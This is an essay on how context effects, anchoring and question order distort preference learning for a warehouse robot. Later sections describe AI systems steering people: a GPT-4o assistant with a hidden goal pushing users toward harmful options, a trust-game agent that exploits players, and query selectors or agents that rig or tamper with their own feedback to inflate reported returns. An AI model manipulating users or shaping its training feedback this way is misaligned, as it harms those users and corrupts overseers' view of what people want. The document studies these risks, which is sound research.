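Simonson and Tversky, in *Choice in Context* (1992), tested whether people judge a tradeoff against the ones they have just seen. Half the participants first chose between computers on which each extra kilobyte of memory cost $4, and the other half between computers on which it cost 50 cents. Everyone then chose between the same computers, on which it cost $2. Those who had seen the expensive memory were much more likely to choose a computer with more memory. Simonson and Tversky call this effect background contrast. They also found it with gifts that combined cash and coupons for books or CDs, and when people had seen only one earlier pair of options.

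| Product | Earlier pairs | Earlier exchange rate | Later exchange rate | Later share choosing more memory or coupons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 3 | $4 or $0.50 per kilobyte | $2 | 52% or 18% |
| Gifts | 3 | $15 or $5 per coupon | $10 | 53% or 27% |
| Computers | 1 | $15 or $0.22 per kilobyte | $2.50 | 62% or 32% |

Every question in these experiments had only two options. Pairwise queries leave no room for a decoy on the same screen, but the previous pair can still serve as context for the current choice.

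Some of this may be sensible, since a buyer who has seen memory at $4 a kilobyte can reasonably conclude that $2 is a good price, much as McKenzie and colleagues would expect. The results for gifts are harder to explain that way, because a book coupon is worth the same to someone whatever gifts they saw earlier. The earlier pairs also differed in how widely each attribute varied, which could also explain the results, but Simonson and Tversky cite a 1983 experiment in which changing the exchange rate affected choices and widening the range did not. Some later researchers have found range effects, so that explanation remains possible.

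In the warehouse, the exchange rate is the amount of safety a manager gives up for each point of speed. Suppose the system adds Crawl, which scores 0.1 on speed and 0.8 on safety. The exchange rate is 0.33 for moving from Crawl to Careful, 1 for moving from Careful to Fast, and 1.67 for moving from Fast to Sprint. If a manager has just compared Sprint with Fast, the rate of 1 should seem low when the next question compares Fast with Careful. If the same manager has just compared Crawl with Careful, it should seem high. If the effect were as large as it was for the gifts, an indifferent manager would pick Fast about 63 per cent of the time in the first case and 37 per cent in the second. With b = 10, the learner would record weights of about 0.57 and 0.43.

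An adaptive learner could easily create these backgrounds. After a pick of Fast it might ask about Sprint and Fast, and after a pick of Careful it might ask about Crawl and Careful. If it then returned to Fast and Careful, contrast would push each manager further towards their first pick. Contrast pushes the other way when the learner moves from Fast and Careful to the outer pairs, since someone who has just compared Fast with Careful will think Sprint gives up a lot of care for its extra speed. The net effect depends on the order of the questions, which the learner's formula leaves out. These predictions extrapolate from shopping experiments with fixed sequences, in which people made the later choices straight after the earlier ones.

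### Ratings that move to fit the choice

Background contrast changes how a tradeoff looks, and choosing may also change how much people care about the attributes. In *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction* (2004), Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak asked 80 students to rate job features, such as a long commute or a private office, and to say how much commute, office, holidays and salary mattered. The students later chose between two offers, one with a short commute and a private office, the other with better pay and more holiday. The researchers placed one offer, selected at random, in a fun part of town, which was enough to decide most students' choices.

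After choosing, the students rated the features of the chosen job more favourably than before and those of the rejected job less favourably. They also gave more importance to the chosen job's strengths and less to its weaknesses, except on salary. These comparisons left out location, so an attractive neighbourhood seems to have led some students to care more about having their own office.

The same thing could happen to a manager who picks Fast because it sounds quieter in the clip. The learner would wrongly attribute that one answer to a preference for speed. But if the manager then came to care more about speed, later answers would appear to confirm the mistake.

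Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak explain the shifts by constraint satisfaction, a process in which people's values and their emerging decision influence each other until they fit together. If they are right, the shift should begin before people decide. In a second experiment, they told another 80 students that a takeover might eliminate one of the jobs and asked them to hold off deciding. Students who went on to choose the better-paid job had already shifted by then. On a scale from −1 to 1, where lower scores favour that job, their average fell from −0.07 to −0.22, and then to −0.27 after the final choice. Students who chose the other job barely changed their ratings of the features, so the support for an early shift comes mainly from one group.

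Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, then measured how long the shifts last. When 28 students rated the job features again a week later, their desirability ratings had returned to their original levels. Their importance ratings, which are closer to a tradeoff weight, recovered less completely. On a scale from 0 to 8, importance started at 5.7 both for features that favoured the chosen job and for those that counted against it. The ratings were 5.9 and 4.6 just after the choice, and 5.2 and 4.8 a week later. With so few students, the remaining gap of 0.4 could be noise.

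In a second experiment, 82 students made two job choices and rated the features again within about 15 minutes. Ratings had returned to their starting point in three of the four groups, but not in the group that had accepted a longer commute for better pay. The researchers have no clear explanation for this exception. In both experiments, the shifts strengthened people's existing leanings.

In fifteen minutes, a manager could answer 20 or 30 questions while the shifts were still strong, and the warehouse might then run on the recorded weight for months. The shifts may also fade more slowly outside the laboratory, because a manager sees the chosen policy at work every day, whereas the students learned before the last ratings that the jobs were no longer available. Simon and colleagues expect that people who keep revisiting a decision may keep reconstructing their preferences.

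### Did choosing change the preference or reveal it?

These studies belong to a long line of research on choice-induced preference change. In the classic design, people rank a set of items, choose between two that they ranked close together, and rank the set again. The chosen item usually rises in the second ranking and the rejected one falls. Psychologists long took this as evidence that people adjust their preferences to reduce the discomfort of giving something up.

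Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), pointed out that the same pattern can appear when nobody's preferences change. Suppose a large group of managers all write 0.5 on a questionnaire about the importance of speed, but half have a true weight of 0.4 and half 0.6. They then choose between Fast and Careful. With b = 10, those at 0.6 pick Fast 69 per cent of the time and those at 0.4 pick it 31 per cent of the time. The true weights therefore average 0.54 among managers who picked Fast and 0.46 among those who picked Careful. If a second questionnaire measures their weights without bias, the two groups will seem to have moved apart after choosing, but only because the researcher sorted them by a choice that reflects differences the first questionnaire didn't detect.

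Chen and Risen also ran experiments in which people ranked the items twice before choosing. The rankings still spread apart in the direction of the later choice, which could not have caused the spread. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015), showed that Chen and Risen's general theorem is wrong as stated, although part of it can be recovered. The objection doesn't depend on the theorem holding in every case, since one example like the managers shows that spreading can occur without any change in preferences.

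The job experiments are open to this objection because they also group students by what they chose. Comparing students by the location they were randomly given would have avoided the problem. The fading is still some evidence of a real shift. If the choice had only revealed stable preferences, the two groups should have differed as much a week later as they did immediately after the choice. But a passing mood that affected both the choice and the ratings made around the same time could also produce a gap that fades.

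Researchers have since developed designs that remove the sorting problem. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 such studies with 2,191 participants. They found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations and no sign that unpublished failures explained it. Johansson et al. (2013) report that false feedback about a choice, as in Wu's swapped replies, can also affect later preferences. Choosing therefore probably does change preferences somewhat, though less than the older experiments implied.

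In a large experiment with real money, *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2023) found no effect of earlier choices on later ones. People first chose between a target lottery and one that was plainly better or plainly worse, so whether they accepted or rejected the target was effectively random and didn't reflect their tastes. They then chose between the target and a new lottery that involved a real tradeoff. Across eight such pairs, the 586 participants in the analysis picked the target an average of 6.05 times if they had earlier accepted it and 6.02 times if they had rejected it. Even in the four hardest pairs, the shares who picked the target differed by at most 3 percentage points.

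This is good evidence that merely choosing something doesn't make people like it more, at least for simple gambles. The evidence is weaker for a learner that discards dominated policies, because its queries never include the kind of easy question that Alós-Ferrer and Granic used to assign choices. Their results don't show whether choices that involve a tradeoff change preferences.

The distinction affects how much a learner should trust a run of similar answers. If an indifferent manager picks Fast by chance and the pick neither reveals nor changes anything, the chance of Fast on the next question is still 50 per cent. If the pick raises the manager's weight to 0.55, that chance rises to 60 per cent. The second pick then depends partly on the first, but the learner counts both as independent evidence.

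### Learning a tradeoff or learning a rule

When a decoy is present, people can choose the option that beats it without deciding how much either attribute matters. Amir and Levav (2008), in *Choice construction versus preference construction*, found that preferences people learned this way were unstable. On their account, people learn to respond to the dominance relation, so they remain unsure of their tradeoffs and have little to guide their choices once the decoy is gone.

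Shen and Liu (2016), in *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences*, reached the opposite conclusion, that comparing options with a decoy helps people work out how much each attribute matters. In their first experiment, 51 students chose from pairs of products in six categories, and 49 chose from the same pairs with a decoy added. After a five-minute break, everyone chose from sets in which a compromise option sat between the original two. Shen and Liu treated choosing the compromise as a sign of uncertainty. The students who had seen decoys chose it 31 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for those who had seen only pairs and 49 per cent for a small group with no earlier choices.

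Their design allows another explanation. It lists the decoy between the other two options, in the same place as the later compromise. If the students saw the options in that order, some may have learned to skip the middle one. They may also have remembered their earlier choices, as Shen and Liu acknowledge.

To deal with memory, Shen and Liu ran a second experiment in which 181 students made six choices between laptops before the final one. The two groups chose the compromise almost equally often, 44 per cent with decoys and 45 per cent without. A difference appeared only when the researchers compared students who had picked the favoured type of laptop the same number of times. That comparison has a problem like the one Chen and Risen identified. Students who picked that type three times without decoys probably liked it more than students who picked it three times with them, so students matched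 by number of picks can still differ in their preferences.

The simpler comparison in that experiment may matter more for preference learning. All the decoys had favoured the laptop with more memory and a slower processor. In the final set, which had no decoy, 18 per cent of the students who had seen decoys chose that kind of laptop, compared with 6 per cent of the others. The decoys were therefore still influencing choices at least five minutes after the students had last seen one. Alós-Ferrer and Granic also tested whether a decoy in an earlier pair affected later choices. They found that later choices were almost the same whether the earlier pair had included a decoy or an option worse than both lotteries. The results may differ because Shen and Liu's decoys favoured the same attribute of the same product six times.

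A learner can also mistake a manager's learned rule for a tradeoff weight. Suppose a manager gets into the habit of rejecting whichever policy has the lowest single score on screen. This manager would choose Careful over Fast, Fast over Sprint, Careful over Sprint and Careful over Crawl. Any weight between 0.25 and 0.5 fits all four answers. But the manager would also choose the balanced policy from the first section, with scores of 0.55 and 0.45, over Careful, which requires a weight above 0.625. The learner would discover the rule only if it asked that question, and it would be unlikely to ask it once its estimate had settled below 0.5.

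### How long effects last and what consistency proves

Shen and Liu note that reports of how long constructed preferences last range from minutes to years, and Kivetz and colleagues complain that few studies check. Even a brief effect can permanently change the record, because the learner keeps every answer and gives it the same weight after the user's preference has reverted.

Consistent answers over a session may be weak evidence of where a preference came from. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec made this point in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). They asked students whether they would buy various goods at a price taken from the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with higher digits tended to offer more. Yet most students also offered more for the better of two similar products, so their values were consistent with one another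 even though an arbitrary number had set the overall level.

The warehouse equivalent would be a manager whose first pair of clips happened to set their idea of how much risk is normal, and whose later answers all followed from that idea. This is only an analogy, since Ariely and colleagues asked for prices, not choices between policies. The original effect is also disputed, and Alós-Ferrer and Granic cite Fudenberg and colleagues (2012) and Maniadis and colleagues (2014) as work challenging it.

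Consistent answers establish that one weight describes what the user did in that session, which is useful if the robot will face similar choices soon afterwards. They can't show that the user had that weight before the first question. Nor do inconsistent answers prove that the user started without one, because the user may have learned something from the clips, as McKenzie and colleagues would point out. To detect an arbitrary starting point, researchers could apply the invariance standard by giving similar users different first questions.

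## Can query selection steer users toward a particular tradeoff?

Steering can happen without anyone intending it. If the display biases every answer slightly in the same direction, a learner can become confident in the wrong weight after only a few questions.

Suppose the warehouse learner, like the original polyhedral method, halves the range of possible weights with every question. To do this, it offers two policies that a user at the midpoint of that range would value equally. Every pair differs by 0.8 in total, as Fast and Careful do, and the display gives the faster policy a constant push of 0.08. A user with a weight of 0.5 who makes no random mistakes therefore answers as if the weight were 0.6, because 0.08 divided by 0.8 is 0.1.

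| Question | Midpoint | Pick with the push | Pick without it | Range that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Faster | Either | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | Safer | Safer | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | Safer | Safer | 0.5 to 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.563 | Faster | Safer | 0.563 to 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.594 | Faster | Safer | 0.594 to 0.625 |

The final range is only 0.03 wide, and it excludes the user's actual weight. The push broke one tie and reversed two answers, yet the five answers are consistent with one another. More questions wouldn't help, because every later midpoint would fall inside the remaining range. A learner that allowed for random mistakes would converge more slowly, but it would also approach 0.6.

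### Starting points in health surveys

Health economists use similar procedures to find out how bad people think an illness is. In a time trade-off, a respondent compares ten years with the illness to a shorter time in full health, and the interviewer adjusts the shorter time until the two seem equally good. *Time trade-off*, an overview of the method, describes three ways of adjusting the shorter time: bisection, which halves the range as in the warehouse example; titration, which moves one step at a time; and ping-pong, which alternates between high and low offers.

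The first offer can change the recorded values, even though it is arbitrary. Augestad, Stavem and colleagues (2016), in *Influenced from the start*, randomly assigned 484 Norwegians to 11 different first offers and had them value eight health states, on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0. The recorded values were 0.37 higher with the highest first offer than with the lowest, and 0.19 higher after the researchers excluded 73 people whose answers suggested they had misunderstood the task.

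The first offer had little effect on the order of the eight states or the distances between them, so the answers looked orderly wherever the questions started. If first questions had a proportional effect on w, a learner that started with a midpoint of 0.7 would record a weight about 0.08 higher than one that started at 0.3. This comparison is loose, and Augestad and colleagues note that some respondents may have said they were indifferent early just to finish, which would exaggerate the first offer's effect.

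The search procedure, like the starting point, can affect the values people report. Lenert, Cher and Goldstein (1998), in *The effect of search procedures on utility elicitations*, randomly assigned healthy volunteers to one of two computer programs that differed only in whether they used titration or ping-pong. The volunteers valued life with symptoms of Gaucher's disease, a rare inherited disorder. Titration produced values 0.10 to 0.15 higher than ping-pong did. The difference persisted when the volunteers repeated the task two and three weeks later, so asking again in the same way would not have exposed it.

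Brazier and Dolan (2005), in *Evidence of preference construction*, compared the same two routes with 58 university staff and students, who chose between living with an illness for certain and a gamble on full health. Each person valued four health states by one route and then three by the other. Titration gave values 0.04 to 0.14 higher than ping-pong for the first four states, but there was little or no difference for the last three, apparently because the first method influenced answers to the second. One respondent said that ping-pong "yo's, yo's you around". The comparison isolates the effect of the route less well than Lenert and colleagues' does, because an interviewer with a visual aid ran the ping-pong version while respondents completed the titration version themselves.

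Two experiments come closer to multi-objective learning. In *The effects of anchoring in interactive multiple criteria decision making solution methods* (1997), people solved a problem with three objectives. The starting point influenced those who used the Zionts-Wallenius method, which asks users to accept or reject particular tradeoffs and rules out weights that conflict with their answers. It did not significantly affect people who could search freely. *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* studied 320 people and found that an analyst's starting point could also affect midvalue splitting, in which people repeatedly name the level of an attribute whose value is halfway between the values of two other levels.

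Augestad and colleagues and Lenert and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a sequence of questions can steer a recorded tradeoff, because they changed the sequence while keeping the options the same. However, their respondents were valuing illnesses they had probably never had, and a manager who had run a warehouse for years might be harder to steer.

### Training policies for the wrong weight

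A survey can return to an option it has neglected, but a multi-objective learner may never have created that option, because it trains policies for the weights it estimates to be likely. Milani and colleagues' system evolves its decision trees this way. *Dynamic Detection of Relevant Objectives and Adaptation to Preference Drifts* (Shavarani, Golabi and colleagues, 2024) describes the same aim in interactive evolutionary methods, which use the user's answers to generate only the parts of the Pareto front that seem to interest that user.

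There is a good efficiency argument for asking users about the current policy's recent behaviour. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that questions about behaviour the policy rarely produces waste the user's feedback. Its method asks about recently generated clips, and this improved performance considerably.

In the warehouse, Fast is the best of the policies for every weight from 0.594 to 0.625. A system that trained more policies for that range would produce variants of Fast, such as Brisk. The user would stop seeing Careful or anything like it, even though Careful is just as good for them.

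Questions about near-copies such as Fast and Brisk also do little to correct the mistake, because the answers carry so little information about w. The utility gap between the two is at most 0.02 for any user weight, so a push of 0.08 would always outweigh it.

Clustering can enlarge the error, because the same push distorts w more when the policies differ less. As the total difference falls from 0.8 to 0.4 to 0.2, the user at 0.5 looks like 0.6, then 0.7, then 0.9. A learner that could revise its range might therefore drift towards speed as its candidates became more alike, and train still faster policies. This happens only if the push stays the same size as the policies converge, and a push from a stretched axis would not stay the same size.

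A narrow set of candidates also makes it harder to follow a user who changes their mind. Shavarani and colleagues cite work by Taylor and colleagues in which a drastic change in preferences could slow the search or leave it stuck. Taylor and colleagues responded by bringing back solutions from an archive.

No published study appears to have measured this loop with real users and tradeoff weights. The nearest evidence comes from simulations of recommender systems, which developers retrain on choices that earlier recommendations influenced. *A Bayesian Choice Model for Eliminating Feedback Loops* (2019) explains that a system will unfairly penalize options it never showed if it doesn't account for how it picked the ones it did show. In the simulations of *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), repeated retraining made users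 behave more alike, and the users who lost the most utility tended to be those who had become most like others.

More recent simulations give conflicting results about whether each person's consumption narrows. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) found that, when users followed recommendations at a fixed rate, the variety of what each one consumed fell over time with every recommender and dataset. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) found that individual online purchases became more varied, although overall demand concentrated on a few popular items. Retraining on influenced choices therefore doesn't always narrow what one person gets. But a recommender's catalogue exists regardless of what the system learns, so these simulations leave out the part of the loop in which alternatives are never made.

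### How far a deliberate push can reach

To make the learner record a particular weight, a query selector would need to control the direction in which it shifts the user's choices. If background contrast works for policies as it did for computers and gifts, the selector could do this by choosing which pair the user sees just before the query.

Suppose the selector can apply a push of 0.08 in either direction to any question in the halving procedure. For the user at 0.5, it can determine the answer whenever the midpoint is between 0.4 and 0.6. Outside that interval, the user's preference determines the answer, so the selector can steer the final range to any weight between 0.4 and 0.6, but no further. With a logistic learner and many questions about Fast and Careful, the selector could get the same result by mixing pushes. Favouring Fast in three-quarters of the questions and Careful in the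 rest would produce a recorded weight of about 0.55.

Even within this limit, the selector can have considerable influence over which policy runs. A manager whose weight is between 0.4 and 0.6 could be recorded on either side of 0.5, and so could get either Fast or Careful. If managers' weights were spread evenly from 0 to 1, a fifth of managers would be in that range. A manager at 0.9 could be recorded anywhere from 0.8 to 1, but would get Fast regardless. The selector could also shift the recorded weight further by showing policies that are more alike. With a total difference of 0.4 instead of 0.8, it could record anything from 0.3 to 0.7 for the user at 0.5, again assuming that the push stayed the same size.

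The limit disappears if part of each push persists in the user's own weight. If 5 per cent persists, each push towards speed makes the weight look 0.1 higher and raises the real weight by 0.005. The 5 per cent is an assumption. Nobody has measured the actual rate, and the evidence on whether earlier choices change later ones is mixed enough that it could be zero. The table shows the weight that the user's next answer would reflect after a series of pushes towards speed. In the last column, a tenth of the accumulated change also fades with each question.

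| Pushes so far | Nothing persists | 5% persists | 5% persists, with fading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

Without fading, the selector can move the weight further with every question until it reaches 1, whereas with fading the weight levels off at 0.65. The record would lag behind because it also includes the earlier answers. After 40 questions without fading, the record would be about 0.70. The user's own weight would also have risen to 0.70, and the next answer would suggest 0.80. The record would then match what the user wanted at the end of the session, so checking it against the user's current preference would reveal no error.

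### Which options should a selector add?

A selector could also steer users by choosing which options to show alongside the main ones. Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Choice Set Optimization Under Discrete Choice Models of Group Decisions*, treat this as a computational problem, asking which options to add so that as many people as possible prefer a chosen target to the other original options.

Under the plain logistic model, adding options cannot steer users toward one original option over another, because it never changes the odds between them. Tomlinson and Benson therefore use models with context effects. In one of them, each added option raises or lowers the utility of every other option by a set amount, and these amounts add up.

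With one person and only two original options, that model makes the problem easy. To promote Fast over Careful, the selector adds every spare policy that helps Fast more than it helps Careful. With three original options, it can be very hard. Suppose the target starts with a utility of 1 and its two rivals with 10 and −10. Each spare option has a strength, which it adds once to the target and twice to the second rival. If the strengths of the added options sum to s, the utilities become

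target = 1 + s, first rival = 10, second rival = 2s − 10

The target ranks first only if s is more than 9 and less than 11, so whole-number strengths must sum to exactly 10. From spare options with strengths of 3, 4, 6 and 9, the selector would have to add the 4 and the 6. Finding numbers in a list that sum to an exact total is called the subset sum problem. It is NP-hard, and no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the length of the list.

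This gives users little protection. A computer could quickly check the million or so sets that a warehouse system with 20 spare policies would have, and no screen would show 20 policies anyway. Tomlinson and Benson also developed approximate methods that did well with models fitted to real data on transport, insurance and online shopping. A poor model of the user would hinder a selector more than the computation would. Tomlinson and Benson predicted how people would choose from the new sets but didn't show those sets to anyone, and they aimed to change a single choice, not a weight estimated from many choices.

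### Adaptive systems that steered people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) tested steering on people in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They trained a neural network to imitate how people behave in a task, then used reinforcement learning to train an agent to steer that network towards a chosen goal. Finally, they tested the agent on new participants.

In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and each choice either earned a reward or didn't. Before every choice, the agent decided which squares would give a reward, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. It got 157 people to choose its target square 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent one might expect from equal rewards. It assigned rewards to the target when people were likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when people were unlikely to choose that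 square.

The agent depended on an accurate model of its users. An agent trained against a standard learning algorithm achieved only 58 per cent when the researchers tested it on the imitation of human players.

In the second task, people pressed a key when they saw a common shape and held back when they saw a rare one. The agent controlled only the timing of the rare shapes. The 139 people who faced its sequence made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for a random sequence. The agent had no information about how each person was responding, so it produced the extra errors without adapting to anyone.

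The third task was an investment game with ten rounds. In each round, a person received 20 units and could invest some with the agent, which got triple the amount and decided how much to return. One agent, trained to maximize its own earnings, played 209 people and earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. It built trust with generous early repayments, then cut them, and returned nothing in the last round. Another agent, trained to equalize earnings, played 155 people and left a smaller earnings gap between the players than the selfish agent or the random partner.

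These results show that an adaptive system can learn to influence people within tight limits. But in two of the tasks it did so through payoffs, which a preference learner doesn't hand out. The second task is closer to query selection because the agent controlled only the order of what people saw, but it caused a lapse of attention rather than a change in priorities.

People also differ in how easily they can be steered. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues analysed adversarial versions of the first two kinds of task and found that people's earlier behaviour predicted how susceptible they were. The roughly 36 per cent who resisted had been close to indifferent beforehand. In the logistic model, by contrast, indifferent users are the easiest to push, so steering through rewards may work quite differently from a context push.

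Conversation can have larger effects. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to discuss hypothetical decisions with one of three assistants built on the language model GPT-4o. Each decision had four fixed options, one good and three harmful. The first assistant was designed to help, the second had a hidden goal of steering the person to a particular harmful option, and the third had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics. People rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

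With either manipulative assistant, about 60 per cent of people's purchase decisions shifted to a harmful option. The share was much lower with the helpful assistant, although Sabour and colleagues give it as 28 per cent in one place and 36 in another. For decisions about emotional problems, the shares were about 42 per cent with the manipulative assistants and 13 per cent with the helpful one. The list of tactics made little difference. People also changed their ratings, so their stated preferences shifted as well as their choices. Most participants still described the manipulative assistants as helpful, though in the purchase scenarios 13 per cent of those with the first and 29 per cent of those with the second mentioned signs of a hidden motive.

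The options were the same for everyone and appeared in random order, so the persuasion came entirely from what the assistants said. The assistants also had each participant's personality scores, which a system that only shows pairs of policies wouldn't normally have. The study applies more directly to a system that talks users through their options while eliciting their preferences. Such a system could influence an answer by describing Careful as slow or Fast as reckless, even if it had picked the pair at random.

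In reward learning, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues deliberately influenced people's answers to make them fit a response model, but they used training, displayed scores and question wording. None of these experiments gave a system a target weight and let it steer people toward that weight only by choosing which policies to show. The evidence from people supports two separate claims, that question order can shift a recorded tradeoff by 0.1 or more and that trained systems can steer other kinds of decisions. A query selector could plausibly combine the two, but how far it could move a real user is still unknown.

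## When does an AI system gain by shaping the feedback it is trained on?

In the halving procedure, a biased display steered the user although nothing in the learner's formula rewarded steering. But if a system's score rises when users change their answers, training can find ways to push them that nobody designed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes influence from an incentive to influence. A system influences a person if the person's preferences develop differently than they would if the system did nothing. Its objective creates an incentive to influence if every policy that is optimal under that objective influences the person. A system can therefore influence people without such an incentive, or have one that it never acts on.

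### A higher score for the wrong policy

Suppose a manager has a weight of 0.45 and is best served by Careful. The questions move the recorded weight to 0.55, but the manager's own weight stays the same. The system then deploys Fast and calculates its return using the recorded weight.

| Weight used | Value of Careful | Value of Fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45, the manager's original weight | 0.565 | 0.525 |
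| 0.55, the recorded weight | 0.535 | 0.575 |

The system reports a return of 0.575, 0.01 more than it would have reported with an accurate record, but the manager has lost 0.04. A designer who looked only at the reported return would think the questions had improved the result.

A selector that maximized reported return and could move the record by 0.1 in either direction would move it down to 0.35, where Careful has a reported return of 0.595, rather than up to 0.55. The warehouse would then run the right policy with an inflated score. Moving the record towards speed gives a higher reported return only if the selector can move it by more than 0.2. With these two policies, the reported return is lowest at a weight of 0.5, where it is 0.55, and rises to 0.7 at a weight of 0 and 0.8 at a weight of 1, so extreme records in either direction score higher.

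### Which scores reward moving the user?

Some ways of scoring a query selector reward it for changing the user but not for causing errors in the learner's record of the user's preferences.

| What the designer scores | Can a wrong record raise the score? | Can changing the user's own weight raise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted information from the next answer | No | No |
| Certainty reached by the end | Yes, if the answers become more consistent | Yes, if the answers become more consistent |
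| Match with later choices | No | Yes, if the change lasts and makes choices more predictable |
| User satisfaction | No | Yes, if the user becomes easier to please |
| Return under the recorded weight | Yes | Yes, if the record follows the change |

The selector calculates predicted information before the user answers, using a response model in which w never changes, so changing the user's preferences can't raise it. The learner's certainty, however, depends on the actual answers. In the earlier example, ten evenly split answers left the learner assigning about 90 per cent probability to 0.5, but ten picks of Fast would have left it assigning more than 99 per cent to 0.7. Steadily pushing an indifferent user toward one option would therefore improve a score based on certainty.

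Testing a record against later choices penalizes a record that is wrong, but the record also scores higher when people have extreme weights, because they are easier to predict. With b = 10, the best possible prediction would be right 60 per cent of the time for a manager with a weight of 0.45 and 96 per cent of the time for a manager with a weight of 0.9.

Satisfaction also depends on whether the manager's own weight changes or only the record of it. If only the record moved to 0.55, the manager would get Fast and value it at 0.525, so their satisfaction would fall. If their own weight also moved to 0.55, they would value Fast at 0.575 and be more satisfied than they originally were with Careful.

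### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn what to aim for while already acting on what they have learned. They define two properties of the learning process. It is uninfluenceable if the agent is only finding out a fact that its actions can't change. Formally, there must be a fixed rule linking each possible environment to a reward function R, such that

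P(R | history) = sum over environments of P(R | environment) × P(environment | history)

The agent's actions can change how much it knows about its environment, but not which reward function is correct in that environment.

The weaker property is unriggability, which requires the expected result of learning to be the same whatever the agent does:

sum over histories of P(history | policy) × (average reward function learned from that history) is the same for every policy

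The main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whatever goal the parent names. Banking is easier to succeed at, and becoming a banker earns 10 points if that is the goal, while becoming a doctor earns 1. The properties of this learning process depend on what the child believes about the parents.

| What the child believes | Chance of hearing "banker" from the mother, from the father | Learning process |
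|---|---|---|
| Both will give the same answer, equally likely to be either | 50%, 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | 50%, 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100%, 0% | Riggable |

In the last case, the child chooses a goal by choosing whom to ask. The child would ask the mother even if doing so lowered the score by one point under both goals, because 9 is more than 1. In the middle case, the child can't favour banking on average, but the choice of parent still determines the goal whenever the parents disagree.

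Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that if the set of possible environments is large enough, any unriggable process has the same expected result as some uninfluenceable one and so leads to the same optimal behaviour. An unriggable process can still be unsafe. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether a chess program is rewarded for a win by white or by black, and the program plays the matching side. The program can beforehand reverse which colour's win is rewarded without changing the side it plays. Each reward still has a 50 per cent chance, but the program now earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

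They also trained agents in a small grid world based on the parents. In one version, the agent already knew that both parents would answer "doctor", but the learning process treated the two goals as equally likely until the agent asked. The agent learned to avoid both parents and collect the banker's money, for a credited score of 4.9. Its score under the correct goal was −0.1, while an agent that pursued that goal directly got 0.9. In another version, the mother was certain to answer "banker", which was correct. The agent still went to ask her because only her answer would count, and the detour reduced its score from 9.9 to 9.5.

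The warehouse learner's process is riggable if the display can add a push of 0.08 in either direction and the response model leaves it out. If users are evenly split among weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the average record after one answer will be 0.52 with a push towards Fast and 0.48 with a push towards Careful. The process still looks unriggable by the learner's own calculations, because a Bayesian learner can't expect evidence to move its estimate in a particular direction.

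### Feedback tampering and assistance games

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) use the term feedback tampering for an agent's influence on how people train or update its reward function. In their example, an agent should bring diamonds to a goal area, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The agent can visit a user who corrects the mistake, or step on tiles that change the rewards directly. An agent that maximizes the reward it observes will make both rocks and diamonds valuable and collect both. An agent that instead judges the future by its current reward function and anticipates later corrections will avoid the user and gather rocks.

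Assistance games give an agent a different reason to ask. *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines them as games in which a human and an assistant act to maximize the same reward function. Research on the idea goes back to Fern and colleagues in 2014 and to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016, who called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In the standard version, only the human knows the reward function, so the assistant learns about it from what the human does.

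In the warehouse, the payoff therefore depends on the manager's true weight, not the recorded one. A question about Fast and Careful is worth asking if asking it reduces the payoff by less than 0.035, the question's value for the decision. The system gains nothing by distorting the record, because deploying Fast for a manager whose true weight is 0.45 yields a payoff of 0.525 whatever weight the system has recorded.

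Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of this for agents that try to maximize the user's intended reward directly. Such an agent would influence the user's feedback only to make it more informative about that reward. The result requires that the feedback doesn't itself affect the state of the world, reveal how the world works or change the rewards. Even then, the agent might seek information in harmful ways, such as by forcefully interrogating the user.

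The agent must also interpret the feedback correctly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that the assistant's beliefs depend on both the action it observes and what it assumes about the human's whole way of acting. An assistant that didn't account for the display's influence would still misread choices of Fast. Everitt and colleagues add that the designer has to specify the right interpretation, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so can't learn that interpretation from data alone.

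Assistance games remove the AI system's incentive to falsify the record if the user's weight is fixed. If the system's questions can change the weight, whether it gains by shaping the feedback depends on which weight determines the payoff. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows the human's preference to differ from round to round and proves fundamental limits to learning optimal assistance in an adaptive setting.

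### Which version of the user should count?

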